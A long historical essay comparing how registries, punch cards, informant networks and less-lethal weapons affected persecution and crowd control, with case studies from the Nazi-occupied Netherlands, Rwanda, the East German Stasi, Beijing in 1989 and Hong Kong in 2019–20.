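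The people listed in a registry do most of the work of keeping it up to date by reporting births, marriages and moves, and clerks do the rest. When Belgium's German occupiers ordered a separate register of Jews in late 1940, Antwerp hired forty temporary staff for it and Brussels hired twenty, according to *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009), a Dutch study of how much registering Jews mattered to their extermination.

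### What punch cards could and could not do

Punch-card machines, which the American inventor Herman Hollerith developed for census work, made large files faster to count. A German salesman, Willy Heidinger, licensed them in 1910 and founded the company Dehomag. According to the magazine Significance, a deal in 1922 left the American company IBM owning 90% of it. The German government used Dehomag's machines for its 1933 and 1939 censuses.

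A clerk read each census form and punched holes in a card, with the position of each hole standing for an answer. In 1933 the code for a Jew was 3. A sorting machine then arranged the cards by category, and a tabulating machine counted them. The government employed thousands of people just to punch the cards.

The result was a table showing, for example, how many Jews lived in a particular city. Such a table can help the police plan a search, especially if it covers small areas. In early 1942 the US Census Bureau helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast by giving it maps of how many lived on each city block. But a table contains no names, and people still had to find out whether a family had recently moved and make the arrests.

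### The German censuses and the deportation lists

The 1933 German census counted Jews by religion. The census of 17 May 1939, which also covered annexed Austria, included an extra form asking whether each of a person's four grandparents was Jewish. The form gave the person's full name, date of birth and address, and people returned it in a sealed envelope. The historians Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth suggested in 1984 that these forms supplied addresses for the deportations, and the Jewish Virtual Library still describes a register based on the census as one source of the deportation lists.

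Jutta Wietog, who studied the surviving records in detail, found that the statistical office did not release the census forms to local registration offices until spring 1941. The mass deportations began that autumn, so the police had time to use the forms, but many of the addresses were two years old. Exner (2002), in *Die Volkszählung von 1939 in Deutschland und Österreich*, concluded that the census might have been used to compile the deportation lists, but that nobody had proved this and it was rather unlikely. The question is hard to settle because the lists seldom record where their addresses came from, and many police files are gone.

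The evidence for Vienna is clearer. More than 90% of Austria's Jews lived there, and the Nazis had driven many of them out of their homes, which made older addresses useless. In a project summary for the Austrian Science Fund, Exner traces the deportation lists to two special counts in September and October 1939. The Jewish Community, which Adolf Eichmann controlled by then, carried out the September count and registered 65,822 people, who had to come in person with their residence papers.

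The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* lists other records the Nazis could use to find Jews, such as the membership records of Jewish communities, church registers of converts, tax records and police files. It also says that neighbours often showed the authorities where Jews lived. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, brought Hollerith machines into the camps' headquarters in 1942, but used them to track prisoners' skills, for instance to find a tailor and send him where he was needed.

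### How the Dutch registry worked

The Netherlands had some of the best records in Europe. Its municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for every inhabitant. The head of the statistics office boasted that year that the new system would follow each person "from cradle to grave".

After invading in May 1940, the Germans first planned to extract a list of Jews from these cards. J. L. Lentz, the Dutch head of the inspectorate that supervised the registers, told them that the cards showed only who belonged to a Jewish congregation, and that working out everyone's grandparents from older records would take years. The Germans therefore ordered anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register in person, starting in January 1941, which passed much of the work to the victims. Very few refused. Many assumed officials could find the information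 anyway and that their neighbours already knew.

*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) gives the total as 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed 140,001 as Jews. Dutch mayors collected the forms. Lentz's office checked them and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted forms, often because a mayor had left out his initials. Tammes found no municipality that sabotaged the work.

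Clerks then marked the registry cards of Jews with a J and fixed a small clip to the top, so that anyone opening the drawer could spot them. The identity cards that everyone had to carry from the summer of 1941 had the same letter if the holder was Jewish. Lentz rented a Hollerith machine to process and count the forms. Twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, a body the Germans had set up to pass on their orders, needed several months to copy the forms for the German office that organised the deportations. The German security police grew impatient and demanded lists directly from the municipalities. Every municipality had to send an alphabetical list with exact addresses, in five copies, before trains began leaving for the death camps in July 1942.

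Tammes thinks that without the tables, thousands more people might have qualified for exemption from deportation. The tables showed 18,886 Jews married to non-Jews, a group the Germans exempted. Lentz's office thought the figure too high, so the Germans made these couples declare themselves again, and only about 9,500 had done so by the end of November 1942.

### Who made the arrests

The Germans had few of their own people in the Netherlands. Their supervisory administration had about 2,000 officials, according to the German education website Lernen aus der Geschichte, and the encyclopedia article *The Holocaust in the Netherlands* puts the German police at 4,700. In a population of around nine million, that is about 0.5 German police per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting the German army or the Dutch police, who were also under German orders.

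With exact addresses, this small force could summon people by post, and many obeyed. Amsterdam police fetched thousands of others from their homes in the evenings. The Germans also gathered Jewish men in labour camps inside the Netherlands, where they were easy to seize. Many took this as a sign that they would not have to go to Poland. In October 1942 the Germans seized these men and their families, more than 12,000 people, in one operation.

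The summonses soon became less effective. From September 1942 about half of those called up did not report, although they risked being sent to Mauthausen concentration camp. At least 28,000 Jews went into hiding. The registry was little help in finding them because it listed the addresses they had left, so the Germans again needed informants and searchers. In Amsterdam the Henneicke Column, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, hunted Jews for a bounty and caught about 8,370, or 155 per member. Branches of the Dutch police arrested about 6,000 more in the city. Croes estimates that the hunters caught at least 12,000 people in hiding across the country, though other historians think the number was somewhat lower.

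The registry still helped the police detect forged identity cards, because they could compare a card with the original record. On 27 March 1943 Dutch resistance members dressed as policemen entered the Amsterdam registry, sedated the guards and set off explosives. They destroyed part of the files, but most survived. The Germans shot twelve of the group. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague where Lentz's inspectorate worked and destroyed most of the original registration forms. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport from the country.

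### The Netherlands, Belgium and France

About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, the highest rate in occupied Western Europe. The figures below come from *The Netherlands*, an essay by Griffioen and Zeller for the Anne Frank House.

| | Jews in 1940 | Killed | Death rate | Share of deportees arrested by local police | Government under occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% | one in four | Nazi civilian administration |
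| Belgium | 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% | one in six | German military |
| France | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% | two in three | German military in the north, French government at Vichy |

All three countries registered their Jews, and a police department in Paris kept its register constantly up to date. Records elsewhere in France were weaker, with missing details and misspelt names, and one French official guessed that a tenth of Jews had not registered. Tammes doubts that such gaps explain why the death rate in France was a third of the Dutch rate.

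Griffioen and Zeller put more weight on who controlled the police. In the Netherlands the German police ran the deportations almost alone. A general strike against the persecution in February 1941 had surprised them, so they then avoided open violence and issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions, which they later withdrew group by group. In Belgium the German police began with violent raids, and the remaining Jews quickly went into hiding. Many were immigrants who had already fled persecution. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already deported most of the Jews.

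French police made most of the arrests in France, which at first let the Germans deport more people than they could have alone. But from October 1942 the French government refused to continue mass arrests. Bishops had protested, the Americans were applying pressure, and Germany later began to lose the war. The deportations stopped for long periods because the Germans still had the registers but no longer had enough police to act on them.

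### How much did the records explain?

In *IBM and the Holocaust*, Edwin Black argues that identifying the Jews was so large a task that it required a computer, and that with Hollerith's technology "Hitler was able to automate his persecution". Friedrich Kistermann had already argued in a 1997 article that punch cards and census work had a "nonrole" in locating victims. The Holocaust Museum also rejects the claim that locating victims relied on modern technology, noting that about 4.5 million of the six million victims lived in Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, where the Germans would not have found such machines.

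Black's critics have the better case on how the Germans found people. In the Netherlands, where the Germans had both good records and a Hollerith machine, typists and municipal clerks made the address lists. Black's argument is stronger on planning and the management of prisoners.

The claim that paper records aided persecution is harder to dismiss. David Luebke and Sybil Milton argued in 1994 that registration was necessary for raids, internment and deportation. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson argue that the Dutch registry played a critical role. They cite the lower death rate of German Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, which they attribute to avoiding registration. That evidence is weak, because about 14,500 German Jews did register, and Croes found that outside Amsterdam they were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. In Amsterdam they were more likely to survive, perhaps because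 German Jews held important posts on the Jewish Council and could delay deportations.

Tammes tested the argument on 21 occupied or allied territories. Among those that registered Jews before deporting them, death rates ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek city under Bulgarian rule. Of the four territories without registration, three lost at least 90% of their Jews and only Denmark lost few. In 1943 the Germans raided the offices of Denmark's Jewish community to get names, but its leaders had moved the files to public archives. News of the planned arrests also leaked, and boats took some 7,200 of Denmark's 8,000 Jews to Sweden, so the lack of a list was only one of several reasons they survived.

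He then compared Dutch municipalities. They all kept the same kind of registry and all cooperated, but 52% of the Jews in Enschede survived, compared with 12% in Winschoten. Zeeland, where officials began listing Jews months before anyone ordered them to, had the highest survival rate of any province.

Croes, who worked with Tammes on these figures, found that fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German. In the province of Utrecht, where about half survived, the Germans left most of the hunt for Jews to a branch of the Dutch detective force and barely supervised it. The detectives let many Jews go, sometimes for money.

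These comparisons show that registration was not indispensable and that being on the list did not doom a person. They are much weaker evidence on whether the registry helped. The registry was the same in every Dutch town, so it can't explain the differences between towns, but it may have raised the death rate in all of them. The eastern territories don't show that lists were useless either. In Latvia and Lithuania, local police and nationalists identified Jews for the Germans, who shot most of them near their homes. A survivor from Kavala thought registration there had been unnecessary because everybody knew who was Jewish.

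A ruler with many willing helpers has little need of a population registry. The Germans had fewer helpers in the Netherlands, and the registry partly made up for the shortage. Croes himself accepts that registration could have made the persecution easier to carry out, but this doesn't mean it determined how many people died.

### Rwanda's identity cards

Rwanda had both good population records and a very large number of killers. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial government used a population registry to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose before, and recorded each person's group on identity cards. Rwanda kept the system after independence. Each local office compiled annual lists of its inhabitants by ethnic group and sent monthly figures to the capital. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organisers of the 1994 genocide used this information to plan and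 carry out the killing of Tutsi.

At roadblocks in Rwanda, the killers often needed only a glance at an identity card to decide whom to kill. But the organisers had no equivalent of the Dutch trains, which carried people to a few camps where a small staff could kill them. Soldiers, militias and ordinary villagers searched houses, fields and churches, and did much of the killing with machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus has estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. Rwanda had about seven million inhabitants, so that is 25 to 30 for every 1,000, a higher ratio than Britain kept in Malaya.

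## The Stasi: files, informants and full-time staff

To repress people preventively, a ruler needs to know what they say and whom they meet, as well as where they live. In communist East Germany, the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, collected this information for four decades and left more than 100 kilometres of files. Its full-time staff grew more than thirtyfold over the same period, so the files did not shrink the workforce. They may still have saved labour that the Stasi then used to watch more people.

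### Counting staff and informants

The Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees on 31 October 1989, nine days before the Berlin Wall opened, according to Gieseke in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook based on Stasi personnel records. East Germany had about 16.4 million inhabitants, or 5.5 Stasi employees per 1,000 people. The Indian forces in Punjab had a similar ratio, but the Stasi worked alongside a regular police force and an army.

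The number of informants is less certain. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported an estimate of 189,000 by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, up from an earlier estimate of 174,000. A government answer recorded by the German parliament, Deutscher Bundestag (2013), gives a much lower figure of 109,000 from the book *Stasi konkret*.

Most of this disagreement is about who counts as an informant. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, 173,000 of the 189,000 worked for domestic departments and most of the others for foreign intelligence. The 173,000 included more than 33,000 openly loyal citizens who had agreed to help, and about 30,000 arrangements with people who lent the Stasi a flat, telephone or letterbox. Someone who lent a room for secret meetings may never have reported on anyone. Without these two groups, about 109,000 remain.

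The size of the staff also depends on who is counted. The 91,015 include a guard regiment of 11,426 soldiers, who did no intelligence work. An internal analysis from 1985 put 22% of employees in guard and security duties and about 20% in typing, supply and similar services. Only 15% were operational officers who dealt with suspects and informants. The payroll also included the shop assistants in the party leadership's housing estate, according to *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archives.

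| Who is included | Number | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Inhabitants for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational officers only (15% of staff) | about 13,700 | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| All full-time staff | 91,015 | 5.5 | 180 |
| Staff and 109,000 informants | about 200,000 | 12.2 | 82 |
| Staff and 174,000 informants | about 265,000 | 16.2 | 62 |
| Staff and 189,000 informants | about 280,000 | 17.1 | 59 |

### From a report to a case

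Suppose a teacher tells a colleague that she and some friends have started a peace group, and the colleague is an informant. The Stasi would typically have handled it like this:

1. The informant met his case officer, often in a borrowed flat, and described the conversation.
2. The officer wrote it up, added his own assessment and passed the information to the evaluation staff.
3. He asked the central registry whether the Stasi already knew the teacher. The registry had one card index arranged by name, which gave a registration number, and another arranged by number, which gave the code name and the department in charge. Nobody could identify an informant from one index alone.
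4. If the suspicion seemed serious, the officer opened an operational case, with a written plan for using more informants, opening her letters or tapping her telephone.
5. The case ended when the Stasi arrested the teacher, recruited her, lost interest or broke up the group by quieter means.

The card indexes saved much of the work in the third step. A clerk could find out in minutes whether an office at the other end of the country had a file on somebody, so two officers did not unknowingly investigate the same person. The first two steps still needed people who could win somebody's trust and judge whether he was telling the truth.

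About 12,000 case officers ran 109,281 informants in 1988, or about nine each, according to the journal Zwie-Gespräch (1994). Most informants acted out of political conviction, and the Stasi seldom used blackmail because it made informants unreliable. But people who disliked the ruling party were careful around its supporters. About half of the informants were party members, and fewer than 4,000 were assigned to infiltrate groups that the Stasi regarded as hostile. Informants could also end the arrangement by telling a friend or a pastor about it, which made them useless to the Stasi, and many did so in the 1980s.

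The Stasi watched the state's own enforcers much more closely than the population as a whole. Its army department was responsible for almost 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees and had 22,585 informants in 1987, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. That is one informant for every 13 people, compared with one for every 87 in the whole population, though some of the department's informants were outside the army.

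### Zersetzung

In the 1970s the Stasi increasingly replaced arrests of known opponents with Zersetzung ("decomposition"). A 1976 directive told officers to ruin opponents' reputations, arrange failures at work and create mistrust within groups. Officers sent anonymous letters, started rumours about affairs and blocked promotions. Sometimes they spread word that a member of a group was a Stasi informant. Victims often could not tell whether anyone was behind their bad luck.

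East Germany wanted diplomatic recognition and Western loans, and political prisoners embarrassed it. Zersetzung, which included turning a group's members against each other, avoided trials but was labour-intensive. A few officers could arrest somebody in one night, while dividing a group this way could take a case officer and several informants months or years. Some historians have suggested that this is one reason the Stasi grew so much in the 1970s.

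The Stasi's department for churches, culture and dissent can explain only a small part of the organisation's growth. In 1989 the department had 461 employees in Berlin and just under 1,000 in the regions, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Together they made up less than 2% of the Stasi's staff. Between 1968 and 1982 the department's Berlin office grew by 78%, while the Stasi as a whole grew by 123%.

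### Opening letters and listening to calls

Letters passed through 15 regional sorting offices, where Stasi employees in postal uniforms picked some out by address, handwriting or appearance, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. They aimed to return these letters to the post within twelve hours. From the 1970s they had machines to steam envelopes open and reseal them. The mail department still had just over 500 employees in Berlin and about three times as many in the regions.

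A thesis by a Stasi officer put one reader's output at about 800 letters a day. That is 36 seconds a letter over eight hours, including handwritten ones, and the Bundesarchiv doubts that anyone could keep up that pace. In the 1980s the Leipzig office had machines that could process up to 1,000 letters a shift. At five minutes a letter, more than ten people would have needed a full day to read them. Because the machines opened letters quickly, the number of readers limited how much mail the office could check.

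Telephone tapping also needed many people to listen. By the late 1980s the Stasi had the equipment to listen to as many as 4,000 domestic calls at once. If each line had carried one hour of conversation a day, hearing all of it once would have taken 500 people. The department responsible for tapping had just over 1,000 staff, who also had to install the taps, maintain the equipment and write reports. About 2,900 other people intercepted radio traffic and calls to and from the West.

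### Why the staff grew

| Year | Full-time staff | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,700 (estimate) | 0.1 |
| 1960 | 18,471 | 1.1 |
| 1970 | 43,311 | 2.5 |
| 1980 | 75,138 | 4.5 |
| 1989 | 91,015 | 5.5 |

The first two figures leave out the guard regiment, which had 4,372 men in 1960, but including it would barely change the trend.

The Stasi did not grow in proportion to the danger the government faced. In June 1953 a workers' uprising took the Stasi by surprise, and Soviet tanks had to put it down. The Berlin Wall closed the main escape route to the West in 1961, which should have made the Stasi's work easier, but the Stasi kept recruiting. It grew fastest from 1968 to 1982, when relations with the West were improving. Gieseke says that historians cannot yet fully explain this, but he attributes it to the leadership's deep distrust of the population. Better relations brought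 West German relatives, diplomats and journalists into the country, and the Stasi wanted to know whom they met. Its counter-espionage department in Berlin grew from about 250 people to 988.

The Stasi also took on work that had little to do with spies. It vetted people who wanted to travel, tried to talk others out of applying to emigrate, and reported on the public mood. Its technical departments grew too, and the Berlin telephone-tapping department nearly quadrupled in size between 1968 and 1982. The personnel department grew fivefold.

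The Stasi's growth looks like the expansion that labor-saving technology can cause when the ruler decides how much work there is. Card indexes probably reduced the number of people the Stasi needed to check any one person in 1980, but it checked many more people. Normal economic planning hardly restrained it. Western experts in the 1980s guessed that it had about 25,000 employees. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, later said he had believed there were 35,000, a claim Gieseke finds implausible.

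In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, ordered his departments not to exceed their existing staff numbers. He cited the strained economy and the small age groups then reaching adulthood, and added that a large staff was a security risk. Staff growth then fell from about 4% a year to under 2%, and stopped in 1987.

### The Gestapo and the Soviet secret police

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, had about 7,000 employees in 1937 for some 67 million people, or 0.1 per 1,000. In 1989 the Stasi had about fifty times as many employees per head. Robert Gellately argued in *The Gestapo and German Society* (1990) that the Gestapo could be so small because ordinary Germans did much of its work. He studied 175 files from Würzburg about sexual relations or friendship between Jews and non-Jews. Reports from the public started 57% of the cases, and the Gestapo's own observation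 started one of the 175.

Neighbours could easily notice these offences, so the share may have been lower for other offences. Eric Johnson, who studied Krefeld and other Rhineland towns in *Nazi Terror* (1999), thinks Gellately's account makes the Gestapo look too passive. For example, the Gestapo used spies, raids and torture against the Communists.

East Germans also denounced each other, but the Stasi relied on this less and less. It distrusted the motives of people who volunteered information and often found the information poor. It preferred informants it had chosen, checked and trained, which required case officers. The difference from Nazi Germany may also reflect how popular the two governments were. Many Germans supported the Nazis, while almost three million people fled East Germany.

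Comparing the Stasi's size directly with the Gestapo's exaggerates the difference, because the Stasi did work that Nazi Germany divided among several organisations. It combined a political police with a foreign intelligence service, passport control, prisons and bodyguards. The Nazi Party also had hundreds of thousands of block wardens who watched their neighbours. But even counting only its operational officers, the Stasi had about eight times as many staff per head of population as the whole Gestapo, including clerks.

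The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had one employee for almost 600 inhabitants, or 1.7 per 1,000. This figure includes more than 200,000 border troops, whereas East Germany's belonged to the defence ministry. Without its border troops, the KGB had about one employee per 1,100 inhabitants, which makes the Stasi look even larger by comparison.

Glees writes in the encyclopedia article *Stasi* that the Soviet Union had one secret police officer for every 5,830 people in the 1930s. He concludes that the Stasi was 83 times larger per head, but he counts informants for the Stasi and only officers for the Soviet police. Counting only officers on both sides, the Stasi was 31 times larger. A small secret police can still be far more violent than a large one, as the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. The Soviet police had little need to identify real opponents, because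 Moscow gave each region quotas of people to arrest and shoot.

### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition that helped bring down the East German government. In June 1989 it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members, and it had informants in many of them. On 31 August Mielke asked his regional chiefs whether another uprising like the one in 1953 was coming. The Leipzig chief told him that the mood was bad but that the government was firmly in control.

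In Leipzig, people gathered every Monday after prayers in the Nikolai Church, and that autumn they began to march. For 9 October the government assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, Stasi employees and factory militia members and ordered them to break up the march. Three days earlier, the local newspaper had printed a militia commander's threat to use weapons if necessary. About 70,000 people came, far more than on any earlier Monday.

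Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, telephoned Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in the party leadership, and asked for a decision. Krenz said he would call back, but Hackenberg and the police chief did not wait. They ordered their men to withdraw and act only in self-defence. By the time Krenz called to approve, the marchers had almost finished their route around the city centre.

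Krenz later took credit for the peaceful outcome, but his call came too late to have caused it. Mary Elise Sarotte's *The Collapse* (2014) puts more weight on the officials in Leipzig. Other historians stress the size of the crowd, which outnumbered the forces by almost nine to one. The forces could hardly have dispersed it without shooting. The marchers also stayed peaceful. Three local party secretaries had joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers broadcast across the city. Some militia members had not reported for duty, and the Soviet troops stationed in East Germany stayed in their barracks. These explanations fit together fairly well, because a huge, peaceful crowd made it much harder for a local official to order an attack, and nobody in Berlin would take responsibility for the order.

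The Stasi's files were of little use by then. Its methods suited the 2,500 activists, whom it could watch, divide or arrest one at a time, but most of the 70,000 marchers belonged to no opposition group. To stop them, the government needed thousands of people willing to attack a crowd from their own city.

Honecker lost power nine days later. According to the Bundesarchiv, Stasi staff were already frustrated by the country's decline and by orders to avoid harsh measures that would look bad abroad. They were heavily armed but did not resist when the Wall opened or when demonstrators occupied their offices that winter. By the end of March 1990 the government had dismissed nearly all of them.

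## Tear gas, water cannon and the police needed to disperse a crowd

Less-lethal weapons, which disperse or disable people without killing most of them, give a small unit facing a large crowd an alternative to retreating or firing, once its only choices. Batons and horses can move a crowd, but only if there are enough officers to get close to it. In Leipzig in 1989, the government had too few men on the streets to disperse the marchers without shooting. Shooting risks outrage, and the men may refuse to do it.

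### Amritsar and minimum force

On 13 April 1919 Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led fifty riflemen into Jallianwala Bagh, a walled garden in the Indian city of Amritsar. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people had gathered there despite a ban on meetings that many had never heard of. Dyer gave no warning. His men fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes, an average of 33 each, and killed at least 379 people.

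Fifty soldiers were enough to overpower the crowd, but the massacre turned much of Indian opinion against British rule and fed Gandhi's non-cooperation campaign of 1920–22. The army removed Dyer from his post. Winston Churchill, then war secretary, defended that decision in a speech reprinted as *Churchill on Jallianwala Bagh Massacre 1919* (1920). He said an officer should ask whether a crowd was attacking anyone and whether it was armed, use no more force than was needed to make people obey the law, and keep to a limited aim. Churchill ruled out "frightfulness", meaning the slaughter of one crowd to terrify a whole district.

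This rule of minimum force made a shortage of men more serious, because it took away the one weapon a few soldiers could use to disperse thousands of people. It didn't end the shooting. In April 1930 British forces fired on a crowd in Peshawar, on the North-West Frontier, and two platoons of the Garhwal Rifles, an Indian regiment, refused to take part. The army court-martialled them.

### Selling gas to the police

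In the United States, at least 29 violent strikes and race riots required federal troops between 1919 and 1921, according to the magazine *Distillations*. General Amos Fries, who ran the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, wanted a peacetime use for war gases because the army was thinking of closing his service. *Tear Gas* (Feigenbaum 2017) describes how Fries and his friends courted journalists, police chiefs and businessmen. In July 1921 one of these friends invited 200 Philadelphia policemen to a field, where a selected group of them tried to capture six men armed with 150 tear gas bombs. The policemen charged three times, and each time the gas drove them back in tears.

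The Lake Erie Chemical Company, founded by a former officer of the Chemical Warfare Service, advertised that one man with its gas could rout a thousand armed men. In 1927 the Service tested a Lake Erie shell designed for firing into rioters' faces. It found the shell useless outdoors and thought it would stop a determined armed man only at point-blank range. The company's claim was more believable for unarmed people, who were the main targets. A Senate committee found that buyers had spent over $1.25 million on tear and sickening gases between 1933 and 1937, chiefly during strikes or in expectation of them. The president of a rival firm admitted to senators that he had never sold any to strikers.

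British ministers openly discussed how tear gas could save manpower. Mankoo (2019), in *A Historical Sociology of Teargas in Britain and the Empire, 1925-1965*, quotes a 1928 memorandum by the war secretary, Laming Worthington-Evans, who wanted to use gas in Egypt. Worthington-Evans argued that its effect depended little on how many police or troops were available, that police could use it earlier than bullets, and that it would make calling in the army less likely. He added that it would leave no dead for opponents to treat as martyrs.

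The British Cabinet at first put off approving tear gas. In 1930 the India secretary, William Wedgwood Benn, argued against it because the wind might blow it into houses, it would affect everyone present, and the police might have to shoot anyway if it failed. Ministers also worried about looking hypocritical because Britain had signed a treaty against using gas in war. They changed their minds after clashes in Palestine in 1933, when police bullets killed 26 civilians. The high commissioner argued that gas would probably have prevented those deaths. The Cabinet approved it for use on crowds there that December, and across the colonies in 1935.

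### What the weapons do and who operates them

Tear gas is usually a fine powder or smoke. Its chemicals attach to receptors on nerve endings and cause burning pain, as Smithsonian Magazine explains. People's eyes water and close, they struggle to breathe, and many panic. One officer with a launcher can make a street unbearable for hundreds of people, but wind and gas masks weaken the effect, and the crowd can return once the air clears.

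Water cannon knock people over or drive them back. A modern German police truck has a crew of five and carries 10,000 litres, which lasts about three minutes at full flow. The truck needs a wide road, somewhere to refill and officers to protect it.

Rubber bullets and bean bag rounds hit one person at a time, so an officer has to choose each target. They are also the most dangerous of these weapons. A 2017 review of medical studies by Rohini Haar and colleagues in *BMJ Open* covered 1,984 people injured by such projectiles, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities. Those figures leave out people who were hit and never saw a doctor, so the risk from each shot is lower than they suggest. Acoustic devices send out a narrow beam of painfully loud sound that can damage hearing, but people can often escape by stepping out of the beam.

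One officer with a gas gun may be able to scatter hundreds of people, but he seldom does it with fewer than twenty colleagues around him. Police use tear gas and water cannon in units because an officer loading a gas gun can't also hold a shield, and officers are still needed to make arrests. The standard British riot unit has an inspector, three sergeants and eighteen constables. Hong Kong's Police Tactical Unit works in companies of about 170. It has over 1,000 officers, who train for twelve weeks, according to the Legislative Council Secretariat's *Policy on police use of force in public order events* (2020).

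### Beijing, 1989

China's government had few police units equipped to disperse a crowd when student-led protesters occupied Tiananmen Square in the spring of 1989. It declared martial law on 20 May and sent troops into Beijing, but residents blocked the roads and the troops pulled back. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding one of the army's best formations, refused to lead his men against the protesters and later went to prison. On the night of 3 June, other troops with rifles and tanks shot their way into the centre. The government put the dead at around 300, including soldiers, while other estimates run from several hundred to a few thousand.

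The prime minister, Li Peng, later told an American visitor that the troops had too little tear gas and no rubber bullets. The explanation was convenient, since the leadership had had two weeks to find another method after the first attempt failed, but China did have few police trained and equipped to move a large crowd without killing people.

The government then acquired equipment and added personnel at the same time. The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security, took over 14 army divisions in the late 1990s and had 660,000 members by 2006, or about 0.5 per 1,000 inhabitants. In 2005 the government also announced special police units for riots and terrorism in 36 cities. Some of this growth was a way to employ soldiers the army was cutting. But there was also more unrest to handle, as the official count of protests and similar "mass incidents" rose from about 8,700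 in 1993 to 74,000 in 2004.

A separate force also made the leadership less likely to have to call on the army again. Since 2018 the armed police have answered only to the party's top military body, so provincial officials can no longer call them out on their own authority.

### Hong Kong, 2019–20

Hong Kong is a better test, because its police already had the weapons and published a lot about how they used them. In June 2019 the city's government tried to pass a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. The police counted 240,000 people at a march on 9 June and 338,000 a week later, while the organisers claimed one million and two million. The force had about 35,900 staff in March 2020, probably including civilians, according to The Standard's *Unrest takes toll on police recruitment*. That is 4.8 per 1,000 inhabitants, about twice the ratio of American police in the 1990s. Even by the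 police count, the second march had more than nine people for every member of the force.

Hong Kong police fired about 1,000 rounds of tear gas in the first eight weeks of the 2019 protests (Hong Kong Free Press, *Hong Kong police made 420 arrests since June 9*, 2019). On 5 August they fired over 800 more (Leung and Sum, *Police fired nearly 1,000 rounds of ammunition during chaos*). By 9 December the total was nearly 16,000, an average of more than 110 rounds a day since early August. Police had made 6,022 arrests by then, yet hundreds of thousands of people had marched the day before (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

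Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong rights groups dispute police claim of 104 cases* (2020) gives the police totals up to February 2020:

| Means of force | Total |
|---|---|
| Tear gas rounds | 16,191 |
| Rubber bullets | 10,100 |
| Bean bag rounds | 2,033 |
| Sponge-tipped rounds | 1,880 |
| Live rounds | 19 |
| Days with water cannon vehicles deployed | 65 |

The police also reported 104 cases of baton use, a figure that rights groups called meaningless because officers used batons so often. By the end of February the police had arrested over 8,000 people, and more than 2,600 people had been hurt, including 590 officers. None of the live rounds killed anyone.

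Protesters adapted to the gas by wearing masks, putting traffic cones over the canisters and pouring water in. When police cleared one street, protesters gathered in another, so officers had to keep moving and had few people to spare for arrests. In November the police instead surrounded the Polytechnic University for twelve days and arrested people as they came out, which took far more officers than clearing a street.

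The police found the extra labour mostly by working longer. A survey by the police watchdog, quoted in Human Rights First's *Hong Kong’s Inquiry Into Police Behavior Falls At First Hurdle*, found that officers spent 47% of their time on protests between June and October. They worked 13.5 hours a day, 5.6 days a week, or about 76 hours against a standard 48-hour week. About 13,000 officers a month drew overtime pay, costing HK$2.52 billion for the financial year, according to the Hong Kong Security Bureau's *Replies to supplementary written questions raised by Finance Committee Members*. If all of them worked such weeks, their extra hours equalled the standard hours of about 7,500 more officers.

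The force also looked for more people. It kept on over a thousand retired or retiring officers (Hong Kong Police Force's *Hong Kong Police Review 2019*), and the government appointed up to 100 prison officers as special constables (*CSD officers to assist Police* (2019)). It then planned 2,543 new posts for 2020–21. But applications to become a constable fell from 10,578 to 6,751 in a year, and the number of constables hired fell from 1,121 to 705. Only 446 officers left unexpectedly between June and February, which was 124 more than in the same months a year earlier but little more than 1% of the force.

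In Hong Kong, the weapons let a police force of fixed size hold out for months with almost no live fire and without a large part of the force quitting, but they did not replace officers. Beijing gathered armed police across the border in Shenzhen but never openly sent them in. The protests faded after the coronavirus arrived in January 2020, and a national security law that June made most organised opposition dangerous. By then the Hong Kong government had withdrawn the extradition bill, as the protesters had originally demanded.

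### Do these weapons shorten protests?

In Hong Kong, tear gas has brought more people out to protest. In September 2014 the police fired 87 canisters at protesters demanding free elections. Thousands more people joined them, and the street occupation lasted 79 days. In 2019 the biggest march came four days after police used gas outside the legislature. The death of a protester, who fell the night before the march, also brought people out.

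Clifford Stott, a British expert on crowds, said in Hong Kong Free Press's *UK expert says Hong Kong police lost credibility during protests* (2020) that this first use of gas and a mob attack at Yuen Long station in July were the two events that changed how protesters saw the police. He blamed poor decisions and did not think the police had planned to provoke anyone. Surveys by the Chinese University of Hong Kong found that the share of residents with no trust at all in the police rose from 6.5% in June to 51.5% in October.

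In *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics* (2022), the political scientists Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld, Alexander Chan and Jungseock Joo used software to estimate the size of protests and the severity of police violence from Twitter photographs for 24 cities in five countries. Protests tended to grow the day after mild repression and to shrink after severe repression, which fits the idea that moderate force angers more people than it frightens. If so, tear gas may often create more work for the police, while a massacre may clear the streets, as it did in Beijing.

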